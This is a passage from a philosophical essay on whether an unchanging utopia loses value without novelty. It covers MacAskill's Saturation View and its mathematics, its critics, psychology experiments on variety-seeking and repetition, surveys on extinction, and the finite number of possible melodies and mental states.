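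It is also hard to tell how much of our unease comes from the repetition. A carpenter might love turning table legs from girlhood, without any exoself, and turn them for sixty years. Her work would be as repetitive as Peer's, but her life seems much better, particularly if people eat at the tables. If Peer's exoself instead gave him a new passion every morning, he would have plenty of novelty, but his interests would still seem to have nothing to do with him. Much of the horror in the original case probably comes from the editing and the pile of unused legs.

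So Peer's case supports the limited premise that contentment alone doesn't prove a life has everything worth having. That is enough to refute a defense of a steady-state utopia that rests only on its people never complaining. It falls well short of showing that repeats add no value, and Peer's evident enjoyment makes that claim harder to believe.

Upbringing also shapes people's tastes, so a critic might call it the exoself of the planet of old concerts, since it teaches each generation to love whatever is available. But upbringing works much less reliably than an exoself. Parents can bring up a child to love quartets, and some children will hate them anyway. Parents probably couldn't bring up a child to spend sixty happy years on tic-tac-toe, because the game has too little in it to keep her interested. The planet's concert-goers could get bored and stay at home, so the fact that the halls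 are still full after ten thousand years is fairly good evidence that the music is worth hearing.

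## A world of identical excellent lives

On the planet of old concerts, the same kinds of lives recur every few generations. A world could also repeat a life by having billions of people live it at the same time. In *The Saturation View*, MacAskill (2026) compares two worlds of the same enormous size. In Variety, everyone has a very good life, and people differ so much in their bodies, personalities, interests and achievements that hardly anyone has a near-duplicate. The best lives are only slightly better than the worst. In Homogeneity, everyone is an exact copy of the best-off person in Variety and lives through the same events.

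MacAskill, who has been working on the question with the philosopher Christian Tarsney, thinks Variety is better. If he is right, a good life adds less value to a world that already contains many lives like it. This is a weaker version of the premise that repeats add no value. His draft states it mathematically, so we can calculate how much value would be lost if an unchanging utopia ended.

### Why familiar principles favour the copies

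Most theories of population ethics rank Homogeneity higher, and MacAskill traces this to two principles. Under the Pareto principle, one world is better than another with the same people if some of them are better off in it and nobody is worse off. Under Anonymity, two worlds are equally good if they have the same number of people at each level of welfare, whoever those people are.

Suppose a painter has a life worth 90, a sailor has one worth 95 and a cellist has one worth 100. Making the painter and the sailor happier, until their lives are also worth 100, is an improvement by Pareto. Replacing them with two copies of the cellist still leaves three lives worth 100 each, so by Anonymity the world is no worse than before the replacement. Three identical cellists are therefore better than the original trio.

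MacAskill rejects the step that introduces the copies. He accepts Anonymity only between worlds that contain the same kinds of lives, and replacing the painter and the sailor removes two kinds. He restricts Pareto in a similar way, because a change that made everyone slightly happier might also make them all alike.

Past societies never faced this choice in a pure form, because enforcing uniformity has tended to make people worse off. MacAskill thinks digital minds could change that, if they are possible. A civilisation could search for the kind of mind that produces the most welfare per unit of resources, then run as many copies of it as its resources allowed.

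MacAskill answered his critics in a second piece, *The Saturation View*, where a commenter suggested another way to resist this conclusion. Relationships may be part of what makes a life go well, and good ones may require people who differ from each other. If so, clones of one person wouldn't be the best-off people possible, and a planner would have to copy whole communities. The commenter didn't think a universe full of copies of an improved Earth was obviously worse than a more mixed one. That seems right, and the planet of old concerts is much more like the repeated Earth than the repeated person. As with the endless video game, some of the bleakness of Homogeneity probably comes from how small the repeated unit is.

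### Four arguments for variety

People might prefer Variety even if they don't value variety for its own sake. A varied society explores and learns more, and anyone who is unsure what makes a life good has reason to support several kinds of life. MacAskill accepts both points but thinks Variety still seems better after accounting for them.

MacAskill imagines a moment of love or insight far more wonderful than anything people have experienced so far. Another moment is very slightly better and uses the same resources, so a civilisation produces that one endlessly and the first never happens. He feels this as a tremendous loss. A reader of *The Saturation View* on the forum LessWrong replied that the feeling could still come from the usefulness of new experiences. If they had no memory of earlier rounds, this reader would pick the better moment every time. Even for people who share MacAskill's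 feeling, the loss is that something good never happens at all, so an unchanging world avoids it if the moment happens there every week.

MacAskill next imagines someone who could live for an extraordinarily long time. They could have many kinds of wonderful experience, or relive the best one over and over without ever getting bored. He thinks most people would choose variety, though what people do when they face repetition is a question for experiments. Some philosophers, including C. I. Lewis and R. M. Hare, have judged outcomes by imagining one person who lives through every life in them. If that person would want variety, then variety across different people's lives should matter too.

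An earlier forum post, *Population ethics and the value of variety*, tests this comparison by adding amnesia. Eating the same flavour of ice cream twice, with a memory-wiping pill in between, seems about twice as good as eating it once. Watching a great film twice this way is more doubtful, and a musician writing a song, forgetting it and writing it again seems like a horror story. So the need for variety may depend on the kind of good and be strongest for creative work. A commenter pointed out that the comparison can also favour sameness. If people want to keep one religion throughout their lives, the comparison implies that a world is better when everyone practises the same religion.

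MacAskill also appeals to things that seem to have special value because they exist at all. Michelangelo's *David* is worth more than any replica, and the replicas matter less the more of them there are. The first journey to the South Pole was a greater achievement than the thousandth. Perhaps experiences are like this too. But only the polar example supports the value of historical novelty, which a steady state lacks. The thousandth explorer's achievement is smaller because it comes late, whereas the problem with a thousand statues of *David* is their lack of variety.

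The remaining argument is that valuing variety solves other problems. If a world's value is the total welfare in it, then for any population with excellent lives, a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion. MacAskill avoids it by capping the total value of similar experiences and assuming that barely good experiences cover only a small part of the range of possible goods. On this view, no number of barely good experiences can match a world rich in better kinds.

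A commenter on MacAskill's forum summary doubted that this works. People could have lives of great joys and great pains that almost cancel out, with every joy and pain different, and enough of these lives would outrank any number of excellent ones. MacAskill accepts a version of this result and doesn't find it repugnant. In any case, this kind of argument gives a theorist a reason to want variety to matter, which is weaker than a reason to think it does.

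### A thousand copies of Virgil

The idea is much older than digital minds. In section 124 of his *Theodicy* (1710), Leibniz mocked the man who fills his library with a thousand well-bound copies of Virgil, because he thought multiplying the same thing was a kind of poverty. In *The Ultimate Origin of Things* he pictured the world as having limited room in space and time, which should hold as many kinds of things as possible. Philosophers since Plato have used similar ideas to explain why a perfect God would create so many sorts of creature rather than only the best sort.

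The library example is weaker than it looks, because the people in Homogeneity are more like readers than books. A man with a thousand copies of Virgil's *Aeneid* needs only one. If he gave them to a thousand households, a thousand people could read it, and none would think their copy superfluous.

Franz Brentano, whose theory of intrinsic value Chisholm (1986) examines critically, recognised variety and progress as separate goods. In his view, other things being equal, two different goods together are better than two of the same kind, and a history that improves is better than the same history in reverse. The planet of old concerts could have the good of variety in full. As a civilisation it lacks the good of progress, although each child who learns the violin there makes some progress in her own life.

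Some people who care about the pattern of goods prefer specialisation to variety. In *Value Theory*, Hurka (2014) describes the view that a person should achieve many different goods and the opposing view that a person should pursue one as far as possible. He finds both plausible at first sight. He says one can similarly hold that a society does best when it excels in many fields, as ancient Greece did. A believer in specialisation could admire even a society that spent ten thousand years perfecting the string quartet.

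### How the view measures variety

MacAskill pictures all possible types of good experience as points in a landscape. An experience's type depends on qualities such as whether it is joyful or peaceful, what it is about and how it unfolds, but not on how good it is. Similar types are close together, and the theory requires a measure of the distance between them.

Each experience adds intensity, in proportion to how good it is, to its own type and to nearby types. A concave function then converts the intensity at each point into what MacAskill calls illumination. Each equal addition of intensity therefore adds less illumination than the one before, and illumination approaches an upper bound but never reaches it. He compares the landscape to a colour wheel with tiny lamps above it. A few experiences make a dark region noticeably brighter, but thousands more barely change a region that is already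 bright.

In symbols, a world's value is

*V* = ∫ *C* φ(*I*⁺) − ∫ *C* φ(*I*⁻),

with both integrals taken over all types. *I*⁺ and *I*⁻ are the intensities of good and bad experience at each type, φ is the concave function, and *C* is the most that each part of the landscape can contribute.

In the draft's toy version, the landscape is a three-by-three grid. An experience in one of the eight outer cells spreads its intensity equally over that cell and all the cells touching it, including diagonally. With φ(*x*) = *x*/(*x* + 1), each cell contributes less than 1. An experience reaches at most six cells, which happens when it is in the middle of an edge, so a world with only one type of experience must score less than 6, however many people it contains. A varied world's score can get arbitrarily close to 9.

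A theory of this kind could count whole lives, instead of experiences, as its value-bearers. MacAskill leans against this because it would favour helping people with unusual lives over helping people with ordinary ones, even when the ordinary people were worse off and stood to gain more.

Measuring the distance between types is a sensible way to decide how finely to count repeats. MacAskill contrasts his view with one in Scott Alexander's story *Answer to Job*, in which two people with exactly the same blissful experience count as one person. An exact copy then adds nothing, but a copy with a slightly different shade of color in the background adds a whole new person's worth of value. On MacAskill's Saturation View, both copies add almost as much value as the original did. By this standard, a new friendship on the planet falls somewhere between a repeat and something entirely new.

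### What a steady state would score

To see what this implies for an unchanging utopia, we can ignore the spreading between types. Suppose each type can contribute at most 1, and each good year spent on a type adds one unit of intensity to it. After *x* good years, that type contributes *x*/(*x* + 1).

A world that spends 100 years on one type scores 100/101, or about 0.99 out of a possible 1. A world that spends one year on each of a hundred types scores 1/2 for each, for a total of 50 out of a possible 100. Both worlds contain the same number of good years, but the second has about fifty times the value.

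Now let the second world go through its hundred types again and again.

| Passes completed | Total score | Added by the latest pass | Most that all later passes could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 66.7 | 16.7 | 33.3 |
| 10 | 90.9 | 0.9 | 9.1 |
| 100 | 99.0 | 0.01 | 1.0 |

The *n*th pass adds 100/(*n*(*n* + 1)), and all later passes together add at most 100/(*n* + 1), even if they go on for ever. This is the exact form of the stopping claim. After ten passes, or a thousand years, everything still to come is worth at most a tenth of what has already happened, and after a hundred passes, at most a hundredth.

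The zero-value claim is much weaker. The first pass alone is worth 50, and every later pass adds something. The second pass is worth a third as much as the first even though it repeats everything in it, so a varied world stays well worth continuing for some time after it runs out of new things.

The equal-loss claim depends on how many types the landscape contains. If there are only a hundred, the world has 90.9 per cent of the greatest possible value after ten passes, and it would be foolish to risk that for a smaller chance of perfection. If there are a million equally valuable types, the world can never reach more than 0.01 per cent. MacAskill takes the second possibility seriously. He thinks a future full of joyful and very diverse human lives might achieve only a small fraction of the possible value if it had no room for radically different kinds of mind.

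But such a world would lack variety, which it could have without endless novelty. The formula doesn't depend on when an experience happens. If a hundred people each live a different type in the same year, they score 50, the same as one person who works through all the types over a century. A civilisation of a million people could cover a million types in its first year and then never do anything new, and no history of discovery could beat its range. So the Saturation View alone doesn't support the claim that a good future must keep discovering things. That claim also needs something like Brentano's good of progress.

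The function *x*/(*x* + 1) also makes repeats lose value unrealistically fast. MacAskill chose it for its convenient numbers, and his preferred version keeps value almost proportional to welfare until near-duplicates are extremely common. He supposes, as an illustration, that it might take trillions of trillions of trillions of copies to get more than halfway to the limit for one type. If ten billion people had the same experience once a second, they would need about three billion billion years to produce a trillion trillion trillion (10³⁶) copies, and the sun will have died long before then. With numbers like these, the planet's ten-thousandth year is worth practically as much as its first, and the stopping claim is false for any period its people could care about.

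MacAskill suggests another way to delay the loss: using a function that stays straight for longer, such as *x*/(1 + *x*ᵏ)^(1/*k*) with *k* = 10. If each pass now adds a tenth of a unit of intensity to each of the hundred types, the first pass adds 10 to the total and the tenth still adds about 6, but the twentieth adds less than 0.01. On this version, there would be good reason for the planet to continue for a long time and then, rather suddenly, almost none. The stopping claim depends on which of these curves is right, and we have no obvious way to find out.

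### A change that benefits nobody

The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that moving from Homogeneity to Variety makes someone's life worse and no one's life better. The painter with a life worth 90 could have had a life worth 100. If she complains, we can tell her that the universe is more varied, but that doesn't benefit her or anyone else.

MacAskill replies that his claim is about the pattern of value in the world, not about whether Variety is better for each person in it. People make similar claims about art, knowledge and the natural environment. A principle that rules out all impersonal values therefore rules out much more than his theory.

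MacAskill also returns to the choice within a single life, where a person who chooses variety over endless repetition of her best moment gives up something at nearly every moment. If she complained on Tuesday that she could be having her best moment instead, she would be missing the point of a varied life. He suggests that, morally speaking, perhaps "we are all living one life", in which case the painter's complaint misses the point in the same way.

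This reply seems much weaker than the first. The person who gives up a perfect Tuesday is still there on Wednesday, can remember both days, and can prefer her life as a whole. No one remembers or enjoys the combined life of everybody in Variety. A reader of *The Saturation View* similarly said that people judge their own lives as wholes much more than they do collections of other people's lives. A commenter on the amnesia post said that someone might dread forgetting everything and starting again, but eleven identical people probably wouldn't be bothered by each other's existence.

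Sometimes variety does benefit people. If everyone chose the most rewarding life available, they might all take up the violin, leaving no one to play the cello. MacAskill thinks variety could also be a moral public good, meaning that people who care about it might all prefer that different groups live differently, although no one could bring this about alone. That would answer Thornley's objection where people care about variety, but not in a world of contented people who never think about it.

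A distinction of Hurka's makes the theory easier to accept. When the value of a whole differs from the sum of its parts, either the parts have changed in value, or they are as good as ever and the difference belongs to the whole. Both readings give the same total. On the second, the lives of the planet's nine-thousandth generation are exactly as good as those of the first, and only the world's total grows more slowly. This reading is less harsh toward later generations, and it fits G. E. Moore's view that a thing's intrinsic value doesn't depend on its surroundings. But anyone who ranks outcomes by the total will still conclude that the later generation's existence makes very little difference.

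### One more life among many

Critics of theories like this one often argue that the happiness of the ancient Egyptians seems irrelevant when people decide whether to have children. In *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*, Tarsney, Geruso and Spears raise this objection against a different theory, which adds up the average welfare of each generation. They argue that it lets the value of a new life depend on other lives that seem irrelevant. The Saturation View also lets the value of a new life depend on such lives.

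MacAskill thinks the dependence is inevitable for anyone who values variety, because a collection can't be varied unless its members differ. But he thinks the dependence is limited, because each experience affects only a tiny part of the landscape. The Egyptians matter only if the new lives would closely resemble theirs and there have already been a great many such lives. If trillions of perfect replicas of Egyptian society had already existed, he thinks it would be natural to take that into account before making another.

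The objection fully applies to a steady-state utopia, where the planet's own earlier generations take the place of the ancient Egyptians and their lives very closely resemble the present ones. A baby born in the nine-thousandth year enjoys her first swim as much as any baby before her, and her great-grandparents' swims don't lessen her enjoyment. If the theory implies that her joy adds almost nothing to the world, many people will count that against the theory.

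The difficulty is worse for pain, because MacAskill by default treats bad experiences the same way as good ones. In the simplified example, the first year of one kind of torture adds 0.5 to the badness of the world, but the hundredth adds only about 0.0001. MacAskill considers this "cheap suffering" problem the strongest argument against his view. If enough suffering of one kind already exists, adding a great deal more of it, together with one barely good life, would be better than doing nothing. A LessWrong reader noted that the view might also make the suffering of factory-farmed animals count for less than many people assume, if their experiences are all fairly similar.

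One option is to put a limit on total good but not on total bad. MacAskill resists this because a tiny chance of sufficiently vast suffering would then outweigh a near-certain utopia. He also argues that any theory that limits how bad things can get faces a problem. Suppose you think the universe is equally likely to be otherwise empty or to already contain enormous suffering. An act would create one barely good life in the empty universe, or a trillion suffering lives in the other. If badness is already close to its limit there, the trillion lives add almost none, so going ahead maximises expected value.

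Some readers also disliked the idea that a variety of tortures is worse than the same torture repeated. MacAskill has mixed intuitions about this, and he says the theory could treat all bad experiences as one type. That would address the complaint, but one more torture among very many would still count for almost nothing.

People who don't believe that suffering matters less when it is repeated also have a reason to doubt the stopping claim. To accept it, they would have to explain, as with the civilisation that replays its worst moment, why repeated joys lose their value if repeated pains stay just as bad.

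If the universe is infinite and varied enough, every kind of experience may already exist infinitely many times elsewhere. In the simplest version of the theory, nothing anyone did could then add value. MacAskill prefers to fix this by using hyperreal numbers, which include infinitely small quantities, so that one more good life still makes an infinitesimal improvement. But in such a universe, a civilisation that kept inventing would be no better placed than the planet of old concerts, since somebody far away would already have had each of its ideas.

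### Whether anyone could draw the map

Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* agrees with MacAskill that a varied future is better than a world of copies, but disputes his explanation of why. It argues that variety matters because people find out what is worth caring about by living differently and arguing over the results. It draws on Wilhelm von Humboldt's idea that people's powers develop only in a variety of situations, and on the idea in Mill's *On Liberty* that nobody can tell in advance which way of life will suit whom. It also cites Karl Popper's argument that we can't know today what people will discover tomorrow. So no theorist can lay out all the possible good experiences, fix the distances between them and say how much each could contribute.

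In his draft, MacAskill concedes part of this. He tells readers to think of types and distances, by default, "just as mathematical structures that generate the axiology we want". He defends this method on the grounds that the structure should capture only variety worth having, and that careful moral judgement has to decide which variety that is. Cosmos Institute considers this the fault in the whole approach, because a function fitted to theorists' intuitions will return those intuitions as results.

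The complaint works well against anyone who claims to have measured the landscape. I made up both the hundred types and the million types, and we can't tell from the theory which is closer to the truth. The complaint is weaker against the modest claim that variety has some value. Someone who can't list every cuisine that cooks might invent can still reasonably think that a city with forty kinds of restaurant has something that a city with one kind lacks.

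Cosmos Institute's own explanation doesn't clearly count against a steady-state utopia. A girl on the planet who gives up the violin for mountaineering is working out for herself what is worth caring about, even if thousands of people before her reached the same answer. She could also encounter Humboldt's varied situations. The planet would fall short only if people had to keep reaching answers that no one had reached before. Popper's argument raises a practical doubt, though. The planet's people know they have found no new kind of good experience for ten thousand years, but they can't know that none remain.

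## What people choose between repetition and variety

Arguments for novelty often rest on what "most of us" would choose. MacAskill, for example, expects that most people who could live for an enormously long time would choose variety over reliving their best moment. No one can test this on lives that long, but psychologists have asked people what sort of ordinary life they want, and have checked whether people dislike repetition as much as they expect to.

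### Happy, meaningful or rich

Psychologists have usually thought of a good life as either happy or meaningful. In *Happiness, Meaning, and Psychological Richness*, Oishi, Choi and colleagues (2020) proposed a third kind, the psychologically rich life, full of varied and interesting experiences that change a person's outlook. They asked 3,728 people in nine countries which of the three lives they would choose if they could have only one.

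According to Scientific American's *In Defense of the Psychologically Rich Life*, more people in every country surveyed chose a happy life than a meaningful or psychologically rich one. Depending on the country, between 49.7 and 69.9 per cent chose a happy life, and between 14.2 and 38.5 per cent chose a meaningful life. Support for a psychologically rich life ranged from 6.7 per cent in Singapore to 16.8 per cent in Germany.

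These figures don't fit well with the idea that happiness is worthless without novelty, since people who believed that would be unlikely to choose a happy life over a psychologically rich one. But nobody told the participants that the happy life would contain nothing new. A forced choice also shows only which of the three goods people would keep, and they might badly miss the other two. People's ideal lives contain all three, according to the British Psychological Society's account of *A psychologically rich life*, a review by Oishi and Westgate (2022).

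Oishi and colleagues also asked 1,611 Americans and 680 Koreans a less direct question: what they regretted most, and whether undoing it would have made their lives happier, more meaningful or psychologically richer. About 28 per cent of the Americans and 35 per cent of the Koreans said richer. Fewer Koreans, 27.6 per cent, said happier. One participant regretted not going to a four-year college and missing out on interesting experiences there.

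Richness may do better on this question because people regret lacking whatever they have least of. *Beyond pleasurable and meaningful* reports that people in the nine countries rated their own lives higher on happiness and meaning than on richness. If that is the explanation, richness might matter more on the planet of old concerts, where people already have plenty of happiness. Quartz reports that the rich life was no more popular in wealthier countries than elsewhere, which is a little evidence against this, though even the wealthiest country surveyed is far from utopia.

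The rich life also includes more than novelty. A Swedish survey, *Individuals’ Assessments of Their Own Wellbeing, Subjective Welfare, and Good Life*, used the adjectives that Oishi's group uses for each kind of life, including "stable", "simple" and "comfortable" for the happy life and "eventful", "dramatic" and "surprising" for the rich one. In *The Signature Emotions of a Happy Life, a Meaningful Life*, Oishi and Cha (2026) looked for the emotions that best identify a rich life and found grief in both of their samples, alongside more attractive emotions such as passion and thrill. Someone who would love to hear new music might still turn down a rich life because she doesn't want the drama. So the share of people who chose the rich life may understate how many want novelty.

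The experiences in a psychologically rich life need to be new only to the person living it, though. A woman on the planet could grow up on a fishing island, study the cello in a city, nurse a dying friend, and take up mountaineering at sixty. Her life would be rich even if thousands of people before her had lived similar ones. A steady-state utopia could therefore have provided the rich life even if everyone in the survey had chosen it.

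Oishi doesn't think richness is a requirement either. He insists that happy lives and meaningful lives are good, and that he isn't calling them "not enough". He claims only that some people want something else. *Differing worldviews* reports that the personality trait that best predicts a rich life is openness to experience, which varies a lot between people. People who write about the far future may well be unusually open, and therefore overestimate how much novelty everyone else wants. A good future could leave room for people who want an eventful life without imposing one on the rest.

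The evidence has some weaknesses. Oishi and colleagues didn't preregister their studies, meaning they didn't publicly commit to an analysis plan beforehand. *The assessment of psychological richness, meaning, and happiness* cites evidence that richness can be measured separately from happiness and meaning, and that people's ratings of their own lives agree reasonably well with ratings by people who know them. This supports the questionnaire but doesn't retest the forced choice. The Templeton World Charity Foundation's project summary, *A Psychologically Rich Life*, states that researchers still need larger cross-cultural studies.

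### Planning more variety than one wants

A survey about ideal lives is useful only if people know how much they would mind repetition. Experiments with snacks suggest that people often misjudge this.

*Diversification Bias* (Read and Loewenstein, 1995) built on an experiment in which Itamar Simonson gave people one snack on each of three days. When people chose all three in advance, 64 per cent picked three different snacks. When they chose each snack on the day, only 9 per cent did. Read and Loewenstein repeated this with 378 students whose classes met weekly, offering them six snacks to choose from. In the standard version, 45 per cent of those who chose in advance picked three different snacks, compared with 8 per cent of those who chose week by week.

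A student might sensibly plan for variety because she doesn't know which snack she likes best, or wants to try several to find out. But in one version, students tasted all six snacks before choosing and still picked just as much variety. The students choosing week by week might also have wanted variety but forgotten what they had eaten, though reminding them of their earlier choices made no clear difference.

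Read and Loewenstein also went back to students who had chosen in advance and asked whether they would now prefer a different snack. Of the 84 who gave complete answers, 37 had changed their minds at least once, and 31 of those 37 now wanted less variety than they had planned. Random changes would mostly have increased variety, because there were six snacks to choose from.

One cause seems to be that people underestimate the time between repeats. A second Snickers bar is unappealing straight after the first, but a week later the first hardly matters. In another experiment, 122 graduate students made imaginary choices of one snack a week for three weeks. Of those who got this question first, 43 per cent chose three different snacks, compared with 26 per cent of those who had just answered the same question about three consecutive days, presumably because the comparison reminded them how long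 a week is. A similar experiment with real snacks had a similar but less clear result.

People could easily make the same mistake when they imagine a steady-state utopia. When they read that the planet has had the same quartets for ten thousand years, they may picture someone hearing them one after another without a break. A resident might instead hear a particular quartet twice a year, with meals, quarrels, swims and other quartets in between.

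Read and Loewenstein found another cause when they handed out sweets on Halloween in 1993. At one house, 13 children could each take any two chocolate bars from two kinds, and all of them took one of each. Another 25 children took one bar at that house and one at the house next door, and only 12 ended up with two different bars. The first group chose both bars together, and people seem to look for variety when they see several choices as a package.

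This matters for MacAskill's argument, in which people choose an immense life all at once. Seen as a whole, a life that repeats one moment looks terrible, but the same person choosing each day separately might pick her favourite moment every time. The daily choices aren't necessarily the right ones. Read and Loewenstein think it is usually better to make choices together, just as someone buying a tie should consider the jacket. If the parts of a life affect each other's value as a tie and jacket do, considering the whole life gives the better answer. We can't learn from the Halloween experiment whether they do, but it shows that people choose variety even when only sweets are at stake.

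### Less fun at the time, better in memory

People also avoid repetition when they choose one thing at a time. In several experiments, Ratner, Kahn and Kahneman (1999, *Choosing Less-Preferred Experiences for the Sake of Variety*) found that people switched to options they liked less, and enjoyed them less than they would have enjoyed repeating a favourite. Ratner and colleagues found no evidence that switching made the favourite more enjoyable afterwards, which might have made the switch worthwhile.

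People in the original study did look back more favourably on varied sequences that included less enjoyable items than on sequences made up only of favourites. Someone who remembers a varied holiday fondly for forty years has gained something real, which may well be worth a few mediocre afternoons, so enjoyment at the time may not be all that counts. In *A Variety of Effects*, Brown and Feinberg (2004) re-analysed the data and found that variety affected enjoyment more than the original analysis had suggested. They think people may remember varied sequences more favourably because of what they actually experienced.

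Either way, the person who benefits remembers the whole sequence, so people on the planet could get the same benefit if their own lives were varied.

In *Which Is Better* (2001), Read and three colleagues had people choose audio tracks to hear one after the other. People most liked the sets with little variety, but were more likely to pick sets with a lot of variety when they chose all the tracks at once. Choosing tracks is more like choosing the planet's concerts than choosing a snack is, although hearing two tracks is very different from hearing quartets for a lifetime.

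### Going round the museum again

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his colleague Jackie Snell had people eat yogurt while listening to the same piece of music every day for a week. On the first day, the participants predicted that they would like both much less by the seventh. They came to like the yogurt more, and their liking for the music fell by less than they had expected.

O'Brien (2019), in *Enjoy It Again*, tested similar predictions in seven studies with 3,356 participants. In the first three studies, everyone visited a museum exhibit, watched a film or played a video game. Some then predicted how much they would enjoy repeating the activity, while others repeated it. Those who repeated it enjoyed it more than the others had predicted, even when they enjoyed it less than the first time. In two later studies, participants gave something up to avoid a repeat that would have been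 at least as enjoyable as the new activity they chose instead.

Boredom may be a signal that something else has become more worth doing, but these participants acted on a mistaken prediction that they would be bored. O'Brien's results suggest why they were mistaken, since the error depended on how complex the activity was, and people who repeated it kept finding things they had missed. As Chicago Booth explains, someone who only imagines a second visit replays the first one in her head, so she finds nothing new.

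This counts against the view that the quartets must have become dull. A reader imagining the planet has only the phrase "the same old music" to go on, and that phrase leaves out most of what a listener could notice in the music. But O'Brien's explanation also partly supports Yudkowsky and Gorman, who think people stay interested only while there is something new to notice. His participants enjoyed their repeats largely because they noticed things they had missed before. The results therefore don't suggest that the players of the endless video game would keep enjoying it, since their moment restarts exactly as before and can't reveal anything they missed.

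O'Brien also warns against reading too much into his results. He told The Citizen that the new option is often better, and that people merely overlook how good a repeat can be. In a later summary, ISSEP's *Bored?*, he adds that how quickly people get used to a familiar thing depends on how new the setting is. A familiar quartet might therefore hold people's attention longer in a barn than in the usual hall. We can't infer from these findings how people would respond to a four-hundredth hearing, let alone a millionth.

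These experiments modestly weaken the appeal to what "most of us" would choose. People who say they couldn't bear an unchanging world are partly predicting that they would be bored, and people tend to overestimate how bored repetition will make them. But the experiments cover only days or weeks and involve things people cared about only slightly, so someone who says she would rather not relive one moment for a billion years may be right.

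### How much people mind losing a utopia

The experiments so far are about repetition within one person's life. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked people directly about extinction, using three outcomes adapted from a thought experiment by Derek Parfit: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of the world's population, and one that kills everyone.

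Most people ranked no catastrophe as best, 80 per cent of people dying as second, and 100 per cent dying as worst. The researchers then asked those people whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. Anyone who picks the latter thinks extinction is uniquely bad, because the lost future matters more to them than the deaths of 80 per cent of everyone alive.

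Some participants got extra information. One group read a reminder that humanity could have a long future if anyone survived. Another group read that the survivors would recover and humanity would live for a very long time in a world "better than today in every conceivable way", with no wars, crime or sadness. The table gives the percentage who found extinction uniquely bad.

| Participants | No extra information | Reminded of the long-term future | Told the future would be a utopia |
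|---|---|---|---|
| British public | 23 | 50 | 77 |
| US public | 19 | 39 | 67 |
| Oxford students | 37 | not tested | 77 |
| People devoted to reducing existential risk | 86 | not tested | 95 |

The last group had only 71 people, but the British and US samples had 1,251 and 855. People's judgements about extinction depend on how good they think the lost future would have been.

The description of the utopia is mostly about happiness and the absence of suffering, and it doesn't mention discovery or creation. Someone who thought a happy future was worth nothing without discovery or creation would have had little reason to mind losing this one. But a participant could easily take "better than today in every conceivable way" to include better science and new kinds of art. In this version, extinction was also described as the permanent loss of all human knowledge and culture, whereas the planet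 of old concerts would keep both. So the result fits both the view that stable happiness is worth a great deal and the view that people were mourning lost progress.

More recent work leaves the same ambiguity. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) found that 69 per cent of a US sample and 70 per cent of a Chinese sample thought extinction within the next century would be bad. Most of the others thought it would be neither good nor bad. One of the reasons people endorsed most strongly was that extinction would cause "the loss of all human progress". That phrase could mean the loss of what humanity has already achieved, which a steady-state utopia would preserve, or the loss of the chance to achieve more, which a steady-state utopia would also lack.

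None of these studies covered a utopia that never changes, and there may be no published study that does. Researchers could easily run one by describing two equally happy futures, one with endless discovery and one with none, and having people compare each with extinction. To test the equal-loss claim, they could ask what chance of extinction people would accept to swap the future without discovery for the one with it.

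If most participants accepted a large chance, their answers would be better evidence than anyone's guess about what "most of us" think, but still only indirect evidence about value. They would be choosing between futures as packages, like the children who took two bars at one house, and they might be imagining a boredom that nobody in the second future would feel. Researchers could avoid some of these problems by interviewing people who already live much as their grandparents did. Those people could tell us how good such a life is to live, but they would be no better placed than anyone else to judge whether a history made up entirely of such lives is missing something.

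## Whether novelty must run out

In his *Autobiography* (1873), John Stuart Mill recalls that during the depression that began when he was twenty, he was "seriously tormented by the thought of the exhaustibility of musical combinations" (reprinted in Futility Closet's *A Niente*, 2012). An octave contains only five tones and two semitones, which can be combined in a limited number of ways. Mill thought that few of these combinations were beautiful and that composers must already have found most of the beautiful ones, which left no room for a long line of new Mozarts and Webers. He later compared his worry to that of the philosophers of Laputa in *Gulliver's Travels*, who feared that the sun would burn out.

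If Mill was right about music, and the same is true of everything else people discover or create, then any civilisation that lasts long enough will stop producing anything new. The planet of old concerts would differ from the most inventive future mainly in having stopped earlier. So if a good future needs unending novelty, it is possible only if there is no limit to the new things people can discover or create.

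### Counting melodies

Suppose a melody has 32 notes and each note can be any of eight pitches. There are 8³² such melodies, or about 8 × 10²⁸. A machine that played a million of them every second would take about 2.5 million billion years to finish.

A listener would tell far fewer apart. If we count two melodies as the same tune when they differ in eight notes or fewer, each melody we pick rules out about 6.4 × 10¹³ others, and we could still pick at least 1.2 × 10¹⁵ different tunes. At ten seconds each, they would take about 400 million years to hear. But Mill thought only a small proportion would be beautiful. Nobody knows that proportion, and how soon the beautiful tunes would run out depends almost entirely on it. If it is one in a billion, there are about 1.2 million beautiful tunes, and a civilisation that found one a day would have them all in 3,400 years.

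Music is also much more than melody. Mermikides (2024), in *Is Music Infinite?*, describes how Damien Riehl and his colleagues used a computer to generate all 68.7 billion twelve-note melodies that can be made from eight pitches. Mermikides objects that the list leaves out harmony, the sound of the instruments and everything a performer adds. He also points out that 146 of 2,715 hit songs use the same four-chord loop but are still different songs.

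Counting all of this makes the total much larger but still finite. A compact disc stores up to 74 minutes of sound as about 5.2 billion 0s and 1s, at a quality close to the limits of human hearing. The number of possible discs is 2 to the power of 5.2 billion, which has about 1.6 billion digits. Nearly all these discs contain noise, but the full set also includes every performance of up to 74 minutes on every instrument, including those not yet invented. Mermikides thinks the number of meaningful discs is "practically infinite". A truly infinite supply would require composers to keep writing longer pieces and listeners to have better and better memories to follow them.

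### Why a finite mind has to repeat itself

A memory of *n* bits, each either 0 or 1, can be in 2ⁿ different states. Suppose a mind runs on such a memory, nothing reaches it from outside, and each state fully determines the next. After at most 2ⁿ states, the mind must return to one it has already been in, and from then on it repeats the same cycle for ever. A mind with three bits, for example, must repeat a state by its ninth. The argument also applies to a whole civilisation, if *n* is the number of bits that everything in its world can store.

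Randomness wouldn't give a mind an endless supply of new thoughts. A mind that sometimes chose at random wouldn't have to follow a fixed cycle, but it would still have only 2ⁿ states, so it would eventually stop entering new ones. New signals from outside wouldn't help either, because a mind of fixed size would eventually respond to every new signal with thoughts it had already had.

This limit can be very far off. A machine with a hundred bits of memory, enough to store about twelve letters of text, could take a billion steps a second for 40 trillion years before it had to repeat a state. Kinds of experience would presumably run out long before exact states did.

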